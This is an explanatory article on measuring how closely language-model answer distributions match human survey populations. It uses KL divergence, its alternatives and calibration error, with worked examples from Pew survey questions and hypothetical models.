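# Measuring how closely language model answers match human populations with KL divergence and calibration error

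## How model answers and human answers are turned into comparable distributions

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. It can answer multiple-choice questions from opinion polls, and researchers often want to know how closely its answers resemble those of some group of people. To find out, they give the model questions that a polling organisation has already asked that group, and compute how much the two sets of answers differ. Social scientists use the result to judge whether a model could stand in for respondents when they pilot a survey. Others use it to see whose opinions a widely used model tends to express.

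KL divergence averages the log ratio between two distributions, and calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a model gives and the frequencies researchers observe. Both require response distributions, which give the share of answers, or of probability, that falls on each option of a question. Researchers have to construct one for the population and one for the model, and their choices determine what the final number measures.

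### Why the most common answer is not enough

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has asked Americans 18 times since 2002 whether a person needs to believe in God to be moral and have good values. *In the U.S. and other countries, fewer people now say it's necessary* (Evans, 2026) reports that in a telephone survey in May and June 2019, 54% said belief was not necessary and 44% said it was. Excluding the 2% who gave neither answer, the shares are 55.1% and 44.9%. A model that always replies "not necessary" matches the majority but doesn't reflect the nearly half of respondents who said belief was necessary. It would also match the majority of Americans in March 2025, who split 68% to 31%, and the majority of Swedes, who split 89% to 10%. A test that compares only the most common answer would therefore give this model the same score in all three cases, even though the distributions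 of human answers differ.

Many survey questions have no answer that a large majority chooses. GlobalOpinionQA collects questions from two cross-national surveys, along with each country's answers. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports that in 56.8% of GlobalOpinionQA's question-country pairs, no option gets more than 60% of respondents. The paper uses the term "majority-default collapse" for a model that concentrates its probability on one option when people's answers are spread over several.

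Averages also hide how answers are distributed. On a four-point scale, a population split evenly between 1 and 4 has the same mean, 2.5, as one split evenly between 2 and 3, even though the first is polarised and the second is clustered in the middle. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, therefore recommend comparing whole distributions rather than average responses. They also gave the goal behind such comparisons its usual name, distributional pluralism. A model has this property with respect to a population if, for any prompt, it is as likely to produce each response as that population is.

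Sorensen and colleagues distinguish distributional pluralism from two other goals that are easy to confuse with it. Overton pluralism means presenting the full range of reasonable answers, and steerable pluralism means faithfully adopting a perspective on request. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference with an invented question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the defensible positions. A steerable model, told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, argues consistently from that priority. A distributionally pluralistic model picks "expand broadly" half the time if half the residents would. Only distributional pluralism requires measuring the divergence between the model's answer shares and the population's. Sorensen and colleagues doubt that it is a good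 goal for some products, such as customer support.

### The human side of the comparison

The reference population is the group of people whose answers the model's are compared with, such as US adults or a panel of physicians. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of human answers into one benchmark and gives each dataset a default population, which the prompt describes to the model. For some datasets that population is something like US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so a model that closely matches their answers may not match those of Americans in general.

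Surveys of all adults rarely reach each group in proportion to its share of the population, so pollsters correct the results with survey weights. Each respondent gets a weight, which is larger if people like them are underrepresented in the sample. An option's share is then the sum of the weights of those who chose it, divided by the sum of all weights. Suppose a population is half young and half old, but a sample of 1,000 contains 300 young people and 700 old ones. If 70% of the young and 40% of the old say yes, a raw count gives 490 yeses, or 49%. Weighting each young respondent by 0.5/0.3 and each old one by 0.5/0.7 raises this to 55%, a majority. A model's answers can therefore be compared with the wrong distribution if the survey counts are unweighted.

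Weighted shares are still estimates. In September 2019, Pew asked the God-and-morality question by telephone and online within the same two weeks and got 59% "not necessary" in one survey and 63% in the other. An earlier Pew experiment found no major difference between phone and online answers to this question, so chance may account for some of the gap. Wu and Bodhwani list other sources of uncertainty in the human shares, including question wording, response order and collection date. They advise researchers to account for that uncertainty in the comparison instead of treating each percentage as exact.

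Once the shares exist, the simplest thing to compute from them is how spread out they are. Entropy does this. For shares p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

measured in bits. It is zero if everyone gives one answer and highest if all options are equally common, which makes the maximum 1 bit for two options and 2 bits for four. The American split of 2019 on God and morality has an entropy of 0.99 bits, almost the maximum. The Swedish one comes to 0.47.

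Entropy gave researchers an early sign that models and people differ in more than their most common answers. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA, a widely used set of questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. They found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 tended to put most of its probability on a single option where human opinion varied a good deal. But entropy ignores which options the answers fall on, so a country that splits 89 to 10 in favour of a proposition has the same entropy as one that splits 10 to 89. High entropy in a model's answers is also ambiguous, because it may reflect real disagreement among people or only the model's uncertainty.

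### Three ways to get a distribution from a model

The most widely used method is to read the probabilities directly from the model. A researcher writes a prompt that contains the question and its lettered options and ends where the answer should begin. The model then computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token (a word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Suppose the letters A, B, C and D receive 0.45, 0.27, 0.09 and 0.09. These add up to 0.90, and the remaining 0.10 is spread over tokens that are not options, such as the first word of a sentence. Dividing each letter's probability by 0.90 gives shares of 50, 30, 10 and 10%. This last step is called renormalisation, and it is similar to how the 2% of Americans who gave neither answer were handled above.

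*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual fixes for three problems with reading a model's answers from its token probabilities. First, more than one token may stand for the same option, so their probabilities have to be added. In a question about the 2016 US election, for example, "donald" and "Tru" both refer to Donald Trump. Second, many companies that offer models over the internet return only the most likely tokens (OpenAI returns 20), so an unpopular option may have no recorded probability. Restricting the model's vocabulary to the valid options solves this. Third, a model may begin with "My answer is", in which case the first token's probabilities don't measure its choice of option. Supplying those words in advance makes the next token the start of the answer. As a further precaution, *Measuring the Machine* (2026) averages the distributions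 from several paraphrases of the same question.

The resulting shares measure how strongly the model favours each letter as its next output. On a factual question they can be read as confidence in an answer, but on an opinion question that confidence may differ from the predicted share of people who would give it. A model could put 95% on "not necessary" because that is very probably the most common American answer, without predicting that 95% of Americans would give it. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, showed this problem by telling models a biased coin's probability of heads and asking them to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads did not track the stated bias.

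Repeated sampling treats the model more like a respondent. The researcher asks the same question many times, records one answer each time, and counts how often each answer occurs. This method doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, and it lets the model write or reason before it answers. The resulting distribution shows how much the model's answers vary under the test conditions.

Those conditions include a setting called temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax. At temperature 1, shares of 50, 30, 10 and 10% stay as they are; at 0.5 they become about 69, 25, 3 and 3%, and at 0 the model gives its top answer every time. If the model replies with a single letter at temperature 1 and the prompt never changes, repeated sampling estimates the token probabilities, but it is slower and noisier than reading them directly. The two methods give different results when the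 model reasons first, because different runs may reach different answers, and token probabilities read after one run's reasoning describe only that run.

Sampling also takes many requests when there are many options. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) describes a test in which Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, chose flight destinations from one airport. It named two destinations over 300 separate requests, but listed 35 when asked once for a full distribution.

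Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorBench*, predict the behaviour of individual people from information about each of them, such as their demographics or earlier choices, and pool the predictions into a distribution. Some of the spread therefore comes from differences between the people described in the prompts. Meister and colleagues instead had a model write 30 answers in one response, as a string of letters. These are not independent draws, because the model conditions each letter on the earlier ones and can balance later answers against them.

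The remaining method is to ask the model for the distribution directly. The prompt names a population and requests a percentage for each option, usually in a fixed format that a program can read, and the model writes something like "A: 40%, B: 35%, C: 10%, D: 15%". This verbalized distribution measures the model's estimate of what people think, which may differ from what the model would answer itself. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) calls the token probabilities "behavior" and the verbalized percentages "knowledge". It tested how often the two agree by prompting three models to predict the opinions of specific national groups in the World Values Survey, a cross-national poll. The two distributions had different top answers on 37% of the questions.

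The distributions also differed in spread. On the entropy scale that Liu and colleagues use, human answers averaged 0.766, token probabilities between 0.17 and 0.51 depending on the model, and verbalized distributions between 0.83 and 0.87. The verbalized percentages were therefore much closer to the human spread, but a little too flat, and some of them may not reflect real knowledge of the population. When the prompt named no group, the verbalized answers of OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct matched Mongolia second best among the 66 countries and regions in the survey, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian opinion is nearly uniform, so a vague guess fits it fairly well.

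Wu and Bodhwani call token probabilities, sampled answers and stated percentages "distinct observables" that researchers should not treat as interchangeable. In practice, results from different methods often appear in the same table. Hu and colleagues take token probabilities from base models, which have only learned to continue text, and stated percentages from models further trained to follow instructions. They do this because each kind of model does better with its own method, and the choice of method can change a score substantially. But a ranking that mixes the two compares how likely one model is to give each answer with another model's estimate of how the public would answer.

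### Four options and three models

A question with more than two options shows why the choice of measure matters. Pew asked Americans what priority the federal government should give to increasing spending on education to improve the quality of life for future generations. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reports shares of 53.8, 34.0, 8.2 and 3.9% across the four ordered options. Three hypothetical models, A, B and C, have the following response distributions on this question.

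| Option | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A top priority | 54% | 40% | 62% | 34% |
| Important, but not a top priority | 34% | 30% | 36% | 54% |
| A lower priority | 8% | 20% | 1.9% | 4% |
| Should not be done | 4% | 10% | 0.1% | 8% |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.49 | 1.85 | 1.08 | 1.49 |

Model A ranks the options in the same order as people do but spreads its answers too evenly. Model B comes close to the human shares for the two popular options, but it would choose the last option only once in 1,000 answers, while 1 person in 25 chose it. Model C uses the human shares with neighbouring options swapped, so its entropy is exactly the same as the human entropy, but it is the only one of the three to get the most common answer wrong.

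Comparing only the top answers rules out C as the closest model to the public but cannot separate A from B, while comparing only entropy would pick C. A better measure requires deciding how serious each error is, including whether underestimating the top option by 14 percentage points is worse than missing nearly all of a 4% minority, and whether it matters that C's misplaced answers were only one step away.

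## KL divergence and the measures that compete with it

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures each error by the ratio between two shares. Write P for the human distribution and Q for the model's. Then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ).

For each option, the formula divides the human share by the model's share, takes the logarithm, and multiplies the result by the human share. This term is positive for options that people choose more often than the model does, and negative for options that the model overuses. The sum of the terms is never below zero, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012), a reference paper on the measure's properties, uses the natural logarithm, which gives a result in nats. Base-2 logarithms give a result in bits, which is a 44% larger number for the same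 divergence.

In the education example, 54% of people's answers and 40% of Model A's are "a top priority", so that option contributes 0.54 × ln(0.54/0.40), or 0.162 nats, to the KL divergence. The table gives the rest of the calculation for Models A and B and the result of swapping the two distributions, which means dividing the model's share by the human share and weighting the log of that ratio by the model's share.

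| Option | A, people first | B, people first | A, model first | B, model first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A top priority | 0.162 | −0.075 | −0.120 | 0.086 |
| Important, but not a top priority | 0.043 | −0.019 | −0.038 | 0.021 |
| A lower priority | −0.073 | 0.115 | 0.183 | −0.027 |
| Should not be done | −0.037 | 0.148 | 0.092 | −0.004 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.095 | 0.169 | 0.117 | 0.075 |

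(The terms are rounded, so a column may differ from its total by 0.001.)

The ranking of the three models depends on which distribution comes first in the KL formula. Model B is the farthest from the public when the human distribution comes first and the closest when the model's does. Model C scores 0.120 in either order because its distribution is the human one with shares swapped in pairs.

### Why the direction matters

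Most of B's people-first score comes from one option. People say the spending "should not be done" 40 times as often as B does, and the formula weights the log of that ratio by the 4% of people who say it. The model-first version weights it by B's share, 0.1%, so the same gap hardly affects the score. A, by contrast, gives the two unpopular options two and a half times as often as people do, and model-first KL weights the logs of those ratios by A's larger shares, 20% and 10%.

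People-first KL is high when a model nearly rules out answers people give, and model-first KL is high when a model often gives answers people rarely choose. Machine-learning papers usually call these forward and reverse KL, with the target distribution in place of the human one. Most comparisons with surveys use people-first KL, including *Measuring the Machine*, which describes the result as how inefficient it would be to describe the human distribution using the model's.

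Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, warn that reversing the order of the distributions could change the conclusion about whether a model represents human opinion. The example shows that they are right. This doesn't make either order wrong, since the two respond to different errors, but readers of a paper that reports a KL divergence need to know which order it used.

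### Zeros and smoothing

People-first KL is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an option that even one person chose. The model that always answers "not necessary" to the God-and-morality question therefore has an infinite divergence from both Americans and Swedes. An option that nobody chose has a weight of zero, so it adds nothing, whatever probability the model gives it.

Probabilities read directly from a model are seldom exactly zero, because softmax gives every token some probability. Zeros come from repeated sampling, where a rare answer may never turn up, and from verbalized distributions, where the model can write 0%. Researchers usually deal with zeros by smoothing, or adding a small constant to every option. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026), for example, adds 10⁻⁹ to the count of every valid answer before computing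 people-first KL.

The size of the constant can matter more than the model's answers. Suppose a model answers the education question 100 times and chooses the four options 58, 34, 8 and 0 times. It is off by four percentage points on two options and exactly right on the others. Adding 10⁻⁹ to each count gives a KL divergence of 0.85 nats, adding half an answer gives 0.05, and adding a whole answer gives 0.03. Guessing uniformly over the four options would score 0.36, so the constant determines whether the sampled model scores much worse than a uniform guess or better than Model A. Making the constant ten times smaller adds another 0.09 nats each time, nearly as much as Model A's entire divergence.

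A tiny constant barely alters the shares, but it can make KL very large because KL depends on the logarithm of the share, and the logarithm of a tiny number is large and negative. After 100 answers without the last option, nobody can tell whether the model's true probability for it is one in 200 or one in a billion. The 10⁻⁹ constant in effect assumes a probability far below one in a billion. When a study averages KL over many questions, a few such zeros can dominate the mean.

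### Log loss and other scoring rules

People-first KL has a close connection to the way forecasters are usually scored. Suppose a model states its probabilities for a question and then each respondent answers. The log loss for a respondent is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the option that person chose. Averaged over the population, it is

−Σ pₖ ln qₖ = H(P) + KL(P‖Q),

where H(P) is the entropy of the human answers, here in nats. This average is also known as cross-entropy. The education question has an entropy of 1.030 nats, so respondents' average log loss is 1.125 for A and 1.199 for B, and the difference between the models is the same as the difference in KL.

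No model can reduce H(P), which measures how much the people themselves differ, so ranking models by log loss on a fixed set of questions gives the same order as ranking them by people-first KL. KL is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise, so log loss is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true distribution. Researchers can compute log loss from individual answers without first estimating the share of the population that gives each answer.

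The difference of 0.074 nats between A and B means that if 100 people answered in exactly the human shares, A's distribution would make that set of answers about 1,600 times as probable as B's would. But A leads only because of the four people who said the spending should not be done, and without them B would be well ahead.

Proper scoring rules can rank the same models differently. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) uses the soft Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between predicted and human shares. This score is also proper, because averaging squared error over individual respondents gives the same score plus a constant that depends only on the human shares. The soft Brier score is 0.039 for A and 0.012 for B, which reverses the ranking from log loss. The rankings differ because squared error counts a prediction of 0.1% for a 4% share as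 a miss of only 3.9 percentage points, while log loss counts it as a factor of 40.

### What a given value means

Hong and colleagues also object that intermediate values of KL are hard to interpret without a baseline. A uniform guess is the simplest one. For a question with k options, its divergence is

KL(P‖uniform) = ln k − H(P).

That is 0.356 nats for the education question, so A, B and C all beat it by a wide margin. The baseline varies widely from question to question. On God and morality, a model that answered 50–50 would score 0.005 nats against Americans in 2019 and 0.37 against Swedes. A KL divergence of 0.1 would therefore be about twenty times worse than guessing for Americans but much better than guessing for Swedes.

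A second way to interpret KL is to convert it into percentage points. Total variation distance, or TV, is half the sum of the absolute differences in share:

TV = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|.

It is the fraction of answers that would have to change to make the distributions equal, and also the largest gap between them on any option or combination of options. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits it:

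TV ≤ √(KL/2), with KL in nats.

(Van Erven and Harremoës write the bound differently because their definition of total variation omits the factor of 1/2.) Under the bound, a KL divergence of 0.01 nats allows a gap of up to about 7 percentage points. An example close to this limit is a 50–50 split among people and a 57–43 split from a model, which gives a KL divergence of 0.0099 nats. A difference of that size would count as large in an election poll.

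A small total variation distance (TV) does not guarantee a small people-first KL. If a model gives zero probability to an answer chosen by 1% of people, its TV may be only 0.01, but its people-first KL is infinite.

### Bounded and symmetric alternatives

Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both infinite values and the choice of direction. It first averages the two distributions to get a midpoint M = (P + Q)/2, then averages the KL divergence of each distribution from that midpoint:

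JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

Any option that people or the model choose has a positive share in M, so the ratios can't become infinite. The largest possible value is ln 2 (0.693 nats), or 1 with base-2 logarithms. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) reports occasional infinite values caused by numerical errors and fixes them by adding 10⁻¹⁰ to every share. Here the true value is finite, so the constant hardly changes it.

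Two further measures appear in this literature. Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the shares:

√(½ Σ (√pₖ − √qₖ)²).

It runs from 0 to 1 and is symmetric. Chi-square divergence divides each squared difference by the model's share, Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²/qₖ, and is even more sensitive than KL to options the model underweights. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) uses both chi-square and Jensen-Shannon divergence in a study of security experts.

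Wasserstein distance differs because it uses the order of the options. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share moved times the number of steps it moves. For ordered options, this equals the sum of the absolute gaps between the two distributions' running totals, which add up the shares from the first option onward. The running totals are 40, 70 and 90% for Model A and 54, 88 and 96% for people, so the gaps are 0.14, 0.18 and 0.06, which sum to 0.38. Dividing by 3, the number of steps from one end of the scale to the other, gives a normalised distance of 0.127.

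| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C | Uses option order? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL, people first (nats) | 0.095 | 0.169 | 0.120 | No |
| KL, model first (nats) | 0.117 | 0.075 | 0.120 | No |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (nats) | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.030 | No |
| Total variation distance | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.24 | No |
| Hellinger distance | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.173 | No |
| Chi-square divergence | 0.16 | 1.73 | 0.25 | No |
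| Wasserstein distance, normalised | 0.127 | 0.073 | 0.080 | Yes |

A matches people better on people-first KL and chi-square, while B does better on model-first KL, Jensen-Shannon, total variation and Wasserstein. Hellinger distance is about the same for both. Counting the measures that favor each would be misleading, because several of them respond to much the same errors. A single option contributes 1.52 of B's chi-square value of 1.73.

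All the measures in the table except Wasserstein belong to a family called f-divergences. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) defines each one by a function f that turns the ratio between two probabilities into a penalty, which is then averaged over the options. Different choices of f give KL in either direction, total variation or Jensen-Shannon. All of these reach their minimum at a perfect match, but they trade errors off differently when a perfect match is impossible.

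Go and colleagues trained small models (up to 1.5 billion parameters) toward various target distributions and found that no divergence was always the best training objective. Jensen-Shannon divergence often struck a good balance, and on many targets, training on it produced models with a lower KL divergence from the target than training on KL did. So a measure that suits evaluation need not be the best one to train on.

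The same measure can also appear under different scales and names. Model A's Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.026 nats, or 0.037 bits. Many papers report the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence and equals 0.19 for A when the divergence is in bits. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) abbreviates the distance as JSD, which elsewhere usually stands for the divergence. Total variation can similarly be confused with the L1 or Manhattan distance, which is twice as large, so A's total variation is 0.18 and its L1 distance is 0.36.

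### When the options have an order

Model C misplaces 24% of its answers, more than either of the other models, so it ranks last by total variation. But every misplaced answer is only one step away from where it should be. Wasserstein distance accounts for how far answers are misplaced, so by that measure C ranks just behind B and well ahead of A.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, found a reversal like this with real models. They had base models answer 59 economic questions from a Pew survey in their own words, as if in an interview, and another model assigned each reply to one of four options. They compared three base models with a uniform guess, once for the general public and once for each of six groups. The base models beat the uniform guess in 20 of the 21 comparisons on Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 on total variation. For the 32-billion-parameter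 Olmo model, the average total variation was 0.274, slightly worse than the uniform guess at 0.271, while its Wasserstein distance was 0.443, better than the uniform guess at 0.582. Whether this model matched American opinion better than a uniform guess therefore depends on whether near misses deserve credit, as they usually do on a scale of agreement or priority.

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, choose Wasserstein distance because KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence ignore how far apart two options are, which they consider inappropriate for ordered survey items. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) also uses Wasserstein distance for attributes such as age and income, because it accounts for the size of a shift.

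The measure has two drawbacks. First, it needs a meaningful distance between options, which many multiple-choice questions lack, as Hong and colleagues point out. If the options are four political parties, the result depends on the order in which they are listed. Second, even on an ordered scale, the usual formula treats every step as equal. In the education example, moving from "a lower priority" to "should not be done" counts the same as moving from "a top priority" to "important", though many respondents would probably consider the first change bigger.

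The second drawback of Wasserstein distance is that it penalises answers in the middle too lightly. Suppose a population is split evenly between the two ends of a four-point scale, and a model splits its answers evenly between the two middle options. The model never gives an answer that anyone chose, so its total variation from the population is 1, the maximum, but its normalised Wasserstein distance is only 0.33. Czolgowski and Iyasele found a milder case when they asked Bielik-11B, a Polish model, to answer as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education and rate how important God is in his life from 1 to 10. Of the real respondents in that group, 37% answered 10, while the model answered 5 about 90% of the time. The normalised distance was 0.365. The distance for a model that always answered 5 could never exceed 0.56 on this scale, however people answered, because no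 option is more than five steps away.

### Why researchers choose the measures they do

Researchers have not agreed on a standard measure. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) acknowledges this and reports cross-entropy, Jensen-Shannon divergence, Manhattan distance and total variation side by side. Researchers tend to give practical reasons for preferring one measure. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels for each of several thousand language-understanding questions. They chose Jensen-Shannon distance as their main measure because it is symmetric, bounded and satisfies the mathematical definition of a distance, and they used KL as a complement.

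Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, justify Jensen-Shannon divergence more fully. It is symmetric, which they think suits comparing two samples better than comparing one with a "true" reference. It stays finite when a model never gives an answer that some people chose, which happens often with finite samples. Unlike a chi-square test statistic, it doesn't grow with the number of respondents.

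Finiteness is a strong reason to use Jensen-Shannon divergence, because smoothing can change KL so much. Symmetry is a weaker reason, because the two distributions usually have different roles. Researchers want to know how well a model represents people, and an opinion the model omits may matter more than one it exaggerates. Jensen-Shannon divergence also limits how much an omitted answer can add to the total. If a model never gives an answer that 4% of people choose, that answer adds only 0.014 nats.

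Chapala and colleagues also note that none of the measures in the table show the direction of an error. They therefore added a signed measure of how far a model leans toward the socially desirable answer, such as more government help with health insurance. On nine questions from a US election survey, GPT-4.1-mini was closer to the respondents than Llama-3.1-70B, with an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.078 against 0.141. But it leaned further toward the desirable answer on average, by 0.187 against 0.117. Llama's average lean was smaller partly because its errors in opposite directions cancelled out. When the researchers ignored the sign, the averages were 0.198 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.178 for Llama.

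Other studies use a separate measure for questions with ordered answers. *Reward Model Perspectives* uses Wasserstein distance for these and Jensen-Shannon distance for the rest, while *Mind the Gap* (2026) relies mainly on Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger and adds Wasserstein to account for order. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) averages Wasserstein and Jensen-Shannon distance with equal weight. The average is convenient for ranking, but readers cannot tell from it whether a model's answers are slightly misplaced or far off.

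*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that is easier to interpret, "soft accuracy", which is the overlap between the two distributions. It adds up the smaller of the two shares for each option, which equals 1 − TV. Model A scores 82% and Model B 90%, which can be read as the proportion of human judgements that each model predicted correctly. Among the six measures the researchers tested, soft accuracy agreed best with people's own preferences between predictions, though the correlation was modest. They left KL out because they expected it to correlate highly with measures already in the test, such as Jensen-Shannon. KL and Jensen-Shannon can still rank models differently, as they do for Models A and B.

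### The case against cross-entropy

The most explicit change of measure came in the Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) competitions, which give teams texts that several people have labelled differently and ask them to predict the share of people who chose each label. The first two competitions scored these predictions by cross-entropy. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organisers dropped cross-entropy for the third because Rizzi and colleagues (2024) had found that it had several counterintuitive properties and that Manhattan and Euclidean distance behaved better, at least for questions with two labels. With more than two labels, none of the measures they analysed guaranteed a fair comparison.

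Cross-entropy can give a wrong prediction a better score than a perfect one. A model that perfectly predicts a 50–50 split scores 0.69, while a model that predicts 90% for a unanimous label scores 0.11, where lower is better. Equal errors can also get very different scores. If 90% of people choose a label, predictions of 80% and 100% are both off by 10 percentage points, but the second has an infinite cross-entropy because it gives no probability to the answers of the other 10%.

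The first oddity comes from the entropy term, H(P). Subtracting H(P) removes it, and it never affects how systems rank on the same items. The second oddity is the zero problem again, which does affect rankings.

LeWiDi-2025 adopted Manhattan distance for irony detection and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. It used Wasserstein distance for sarcasm, which people had rated from 1 to 6, and for paraphrases, rated from −5 to 5. Leonardelli and colleagues found the new measures intuitive and robust, but they note that the maximum Wasserstein distance depends on the dataset, so scores can't be compared directly across datasets. The lowest average distance was 0.746 for sarcasm and 0.983 for paraphrases. Dividing by the length of each scale gives 0.149 and 0.098, which reverses the order, so the raw distances don't show that sarcasm was easier to predict.

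Manhattan distance can favor a wrong prediction when each item has few labels, as in the irony dataset, which has about five per item. Suppose 10% of a large population would call a reply ironic. Five randomly chosen people will all say "not ironic" 59% of the time, and the prediction with the smallest expected Manhattan distance from their answers is 0%. A system that correctly predicted 10% would do worse on average. Log loss and squared error don't have this problem, because a prediction of 10% gives the best expected score on both. Squared error is also bounded, so for sparse labels it seems a better replacement for cross-entropy than Manhattan distance, which LeWiDi chose. Teams build their systems around the score, and one that trained its model directly on Manhattan distance tied for first place on irony.

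### Which measure suits which question

People-first KL is the most informative of these measures for detecting whether a model leaves out opinions that people hold, provided researchers report how they handled zeros. Log loss serves the same purpose when only individual answers are available. Model-first KL is suited to detecting whether a simulated population expresses views that hardly anyone has.

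Total variation is the best choice for telling a general reader how far apart two distributions are, because a total variation of 0.10 means that one answer in ten would have to change for them to match. It also works well alongside KL. *Measuring the Machine* reports both L1 distance and KL, and uses the difference between them to tell whether a mismatch is broad or concentrated in minority answers. Model B's mismatch is concentrated in minority answers, since it has the lower total variation but the higher people-first KL.

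Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger are convenient for averaging over many questions in which some answers never occur. Wasserstein distance suits ordered options, ideally reported with total variation in case the population is polarised. A general conclusion should hold under more than one measure. For example, *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compares the solutions that people and models choose for puzzles with several valid answers. It found that any two models were closer to each other than any model was to people, whether the distance was total variation, Jensen-Shannon or Hellinger.

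None of these measures is enough to show whether a model could replace individual respondents, because each is calculated one question at a time. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) also compared how answers to different questions correlate. A Mistral model that reasoned before answering had the lowest KL divergence from US respondents, 0.26, but the distance between its correlations and theirs was 1.62 on the paper's scale. The distance between human populations was at most 0.95.

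## Calibration error when people disagree

KL divergence and its alternatives compare two distributions one question at a time, while calibration is measured across many predictions. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how far a model is from being calibrated.

To compute it, researchers take the model's most probable option on each question and call its probability the model's confidence. They sort the questions into bins by confidence. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the accuracy, which is the share of questions on which the top option was correct. ECE is the average gap, with larger bins counting for more:

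ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|,

where nₖ is the number of questions in bin k and N is the total. Here is the calculation for a hypothetical model that answered 1,000 questions.

| Confidence bin | Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4–0.6 | 200 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 300 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
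| 0.8–1.0 | 500 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.070 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.104. This model is overconfident, since its confidence exceeds its accuracy in every bin. An underconfident model could have the same ECE, because the formula uses the absolute value of the gap.

### Why the majority label is the wrong target

Accuracy requires a correct answer. When several people have labelled each item, researchers usually treat the most common label as correct. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed that this practice produces absurd results when people disagree about an item.

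Their argument uses an imaginary "oracle" that gives the exact share of people who chose each label for every item. Its top option is always the majority label, so its accuracy is 100% in every bin. Its confidence is the majority's share, which is below 100% whenever anyone dissented. If people split 60–40 on an item, the oracle gives the majority label 60%, gets the item right, and counts as underconfident by 40 percentage points. Its ECE is therefore one minus the average majority share, and would reach zero only if the oracle overstated how much people agree.

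Baan and colleagues tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels per item collected by Nie and colleagues. Each item is a pair of sentences, and people judge whether the second is definitely correct given the first, definitely incorrect, or neither. In one pair, an elderly woman crafts a design on a loom, and the second sentence states that she is sewing. The 100 answers split 35, 34 and 31. On about 1,500 such items, the oracle had an ECE of 0.25, which means that the most common label received 75% of the answers on average. RoBERTa, a small language model that the researchers had trained to classify sentence pairs, got the most common label wrong on a quarter of the items but had an ECE of 0.14. By this measure, it was better calibrated than the oracle, which matches the human answers exactly.

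The oracle's ECE is large partly because the dataset's creators chose items on which at most three of five earlier labellers had agreed. On items that nearly everyone labels the same way, its ECE would be close to zero.

### Measuring calibration to human uncertainty

Baan and colleagues proposed a different standard, calibration to human uncertainty. It requires that on each item the model's probabilities equal the shares of people who chose each option. They measure departures from it in three ways:

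- DistCE is the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the human shares on an item.
- EntCE is the entropy of the model's probabilities minus the entropy of the human shares. It is positive if the model is too uncertain and negative if it is too certain.
- RankCS is the fraction of items on which the model puts all the options in the same order as people do.

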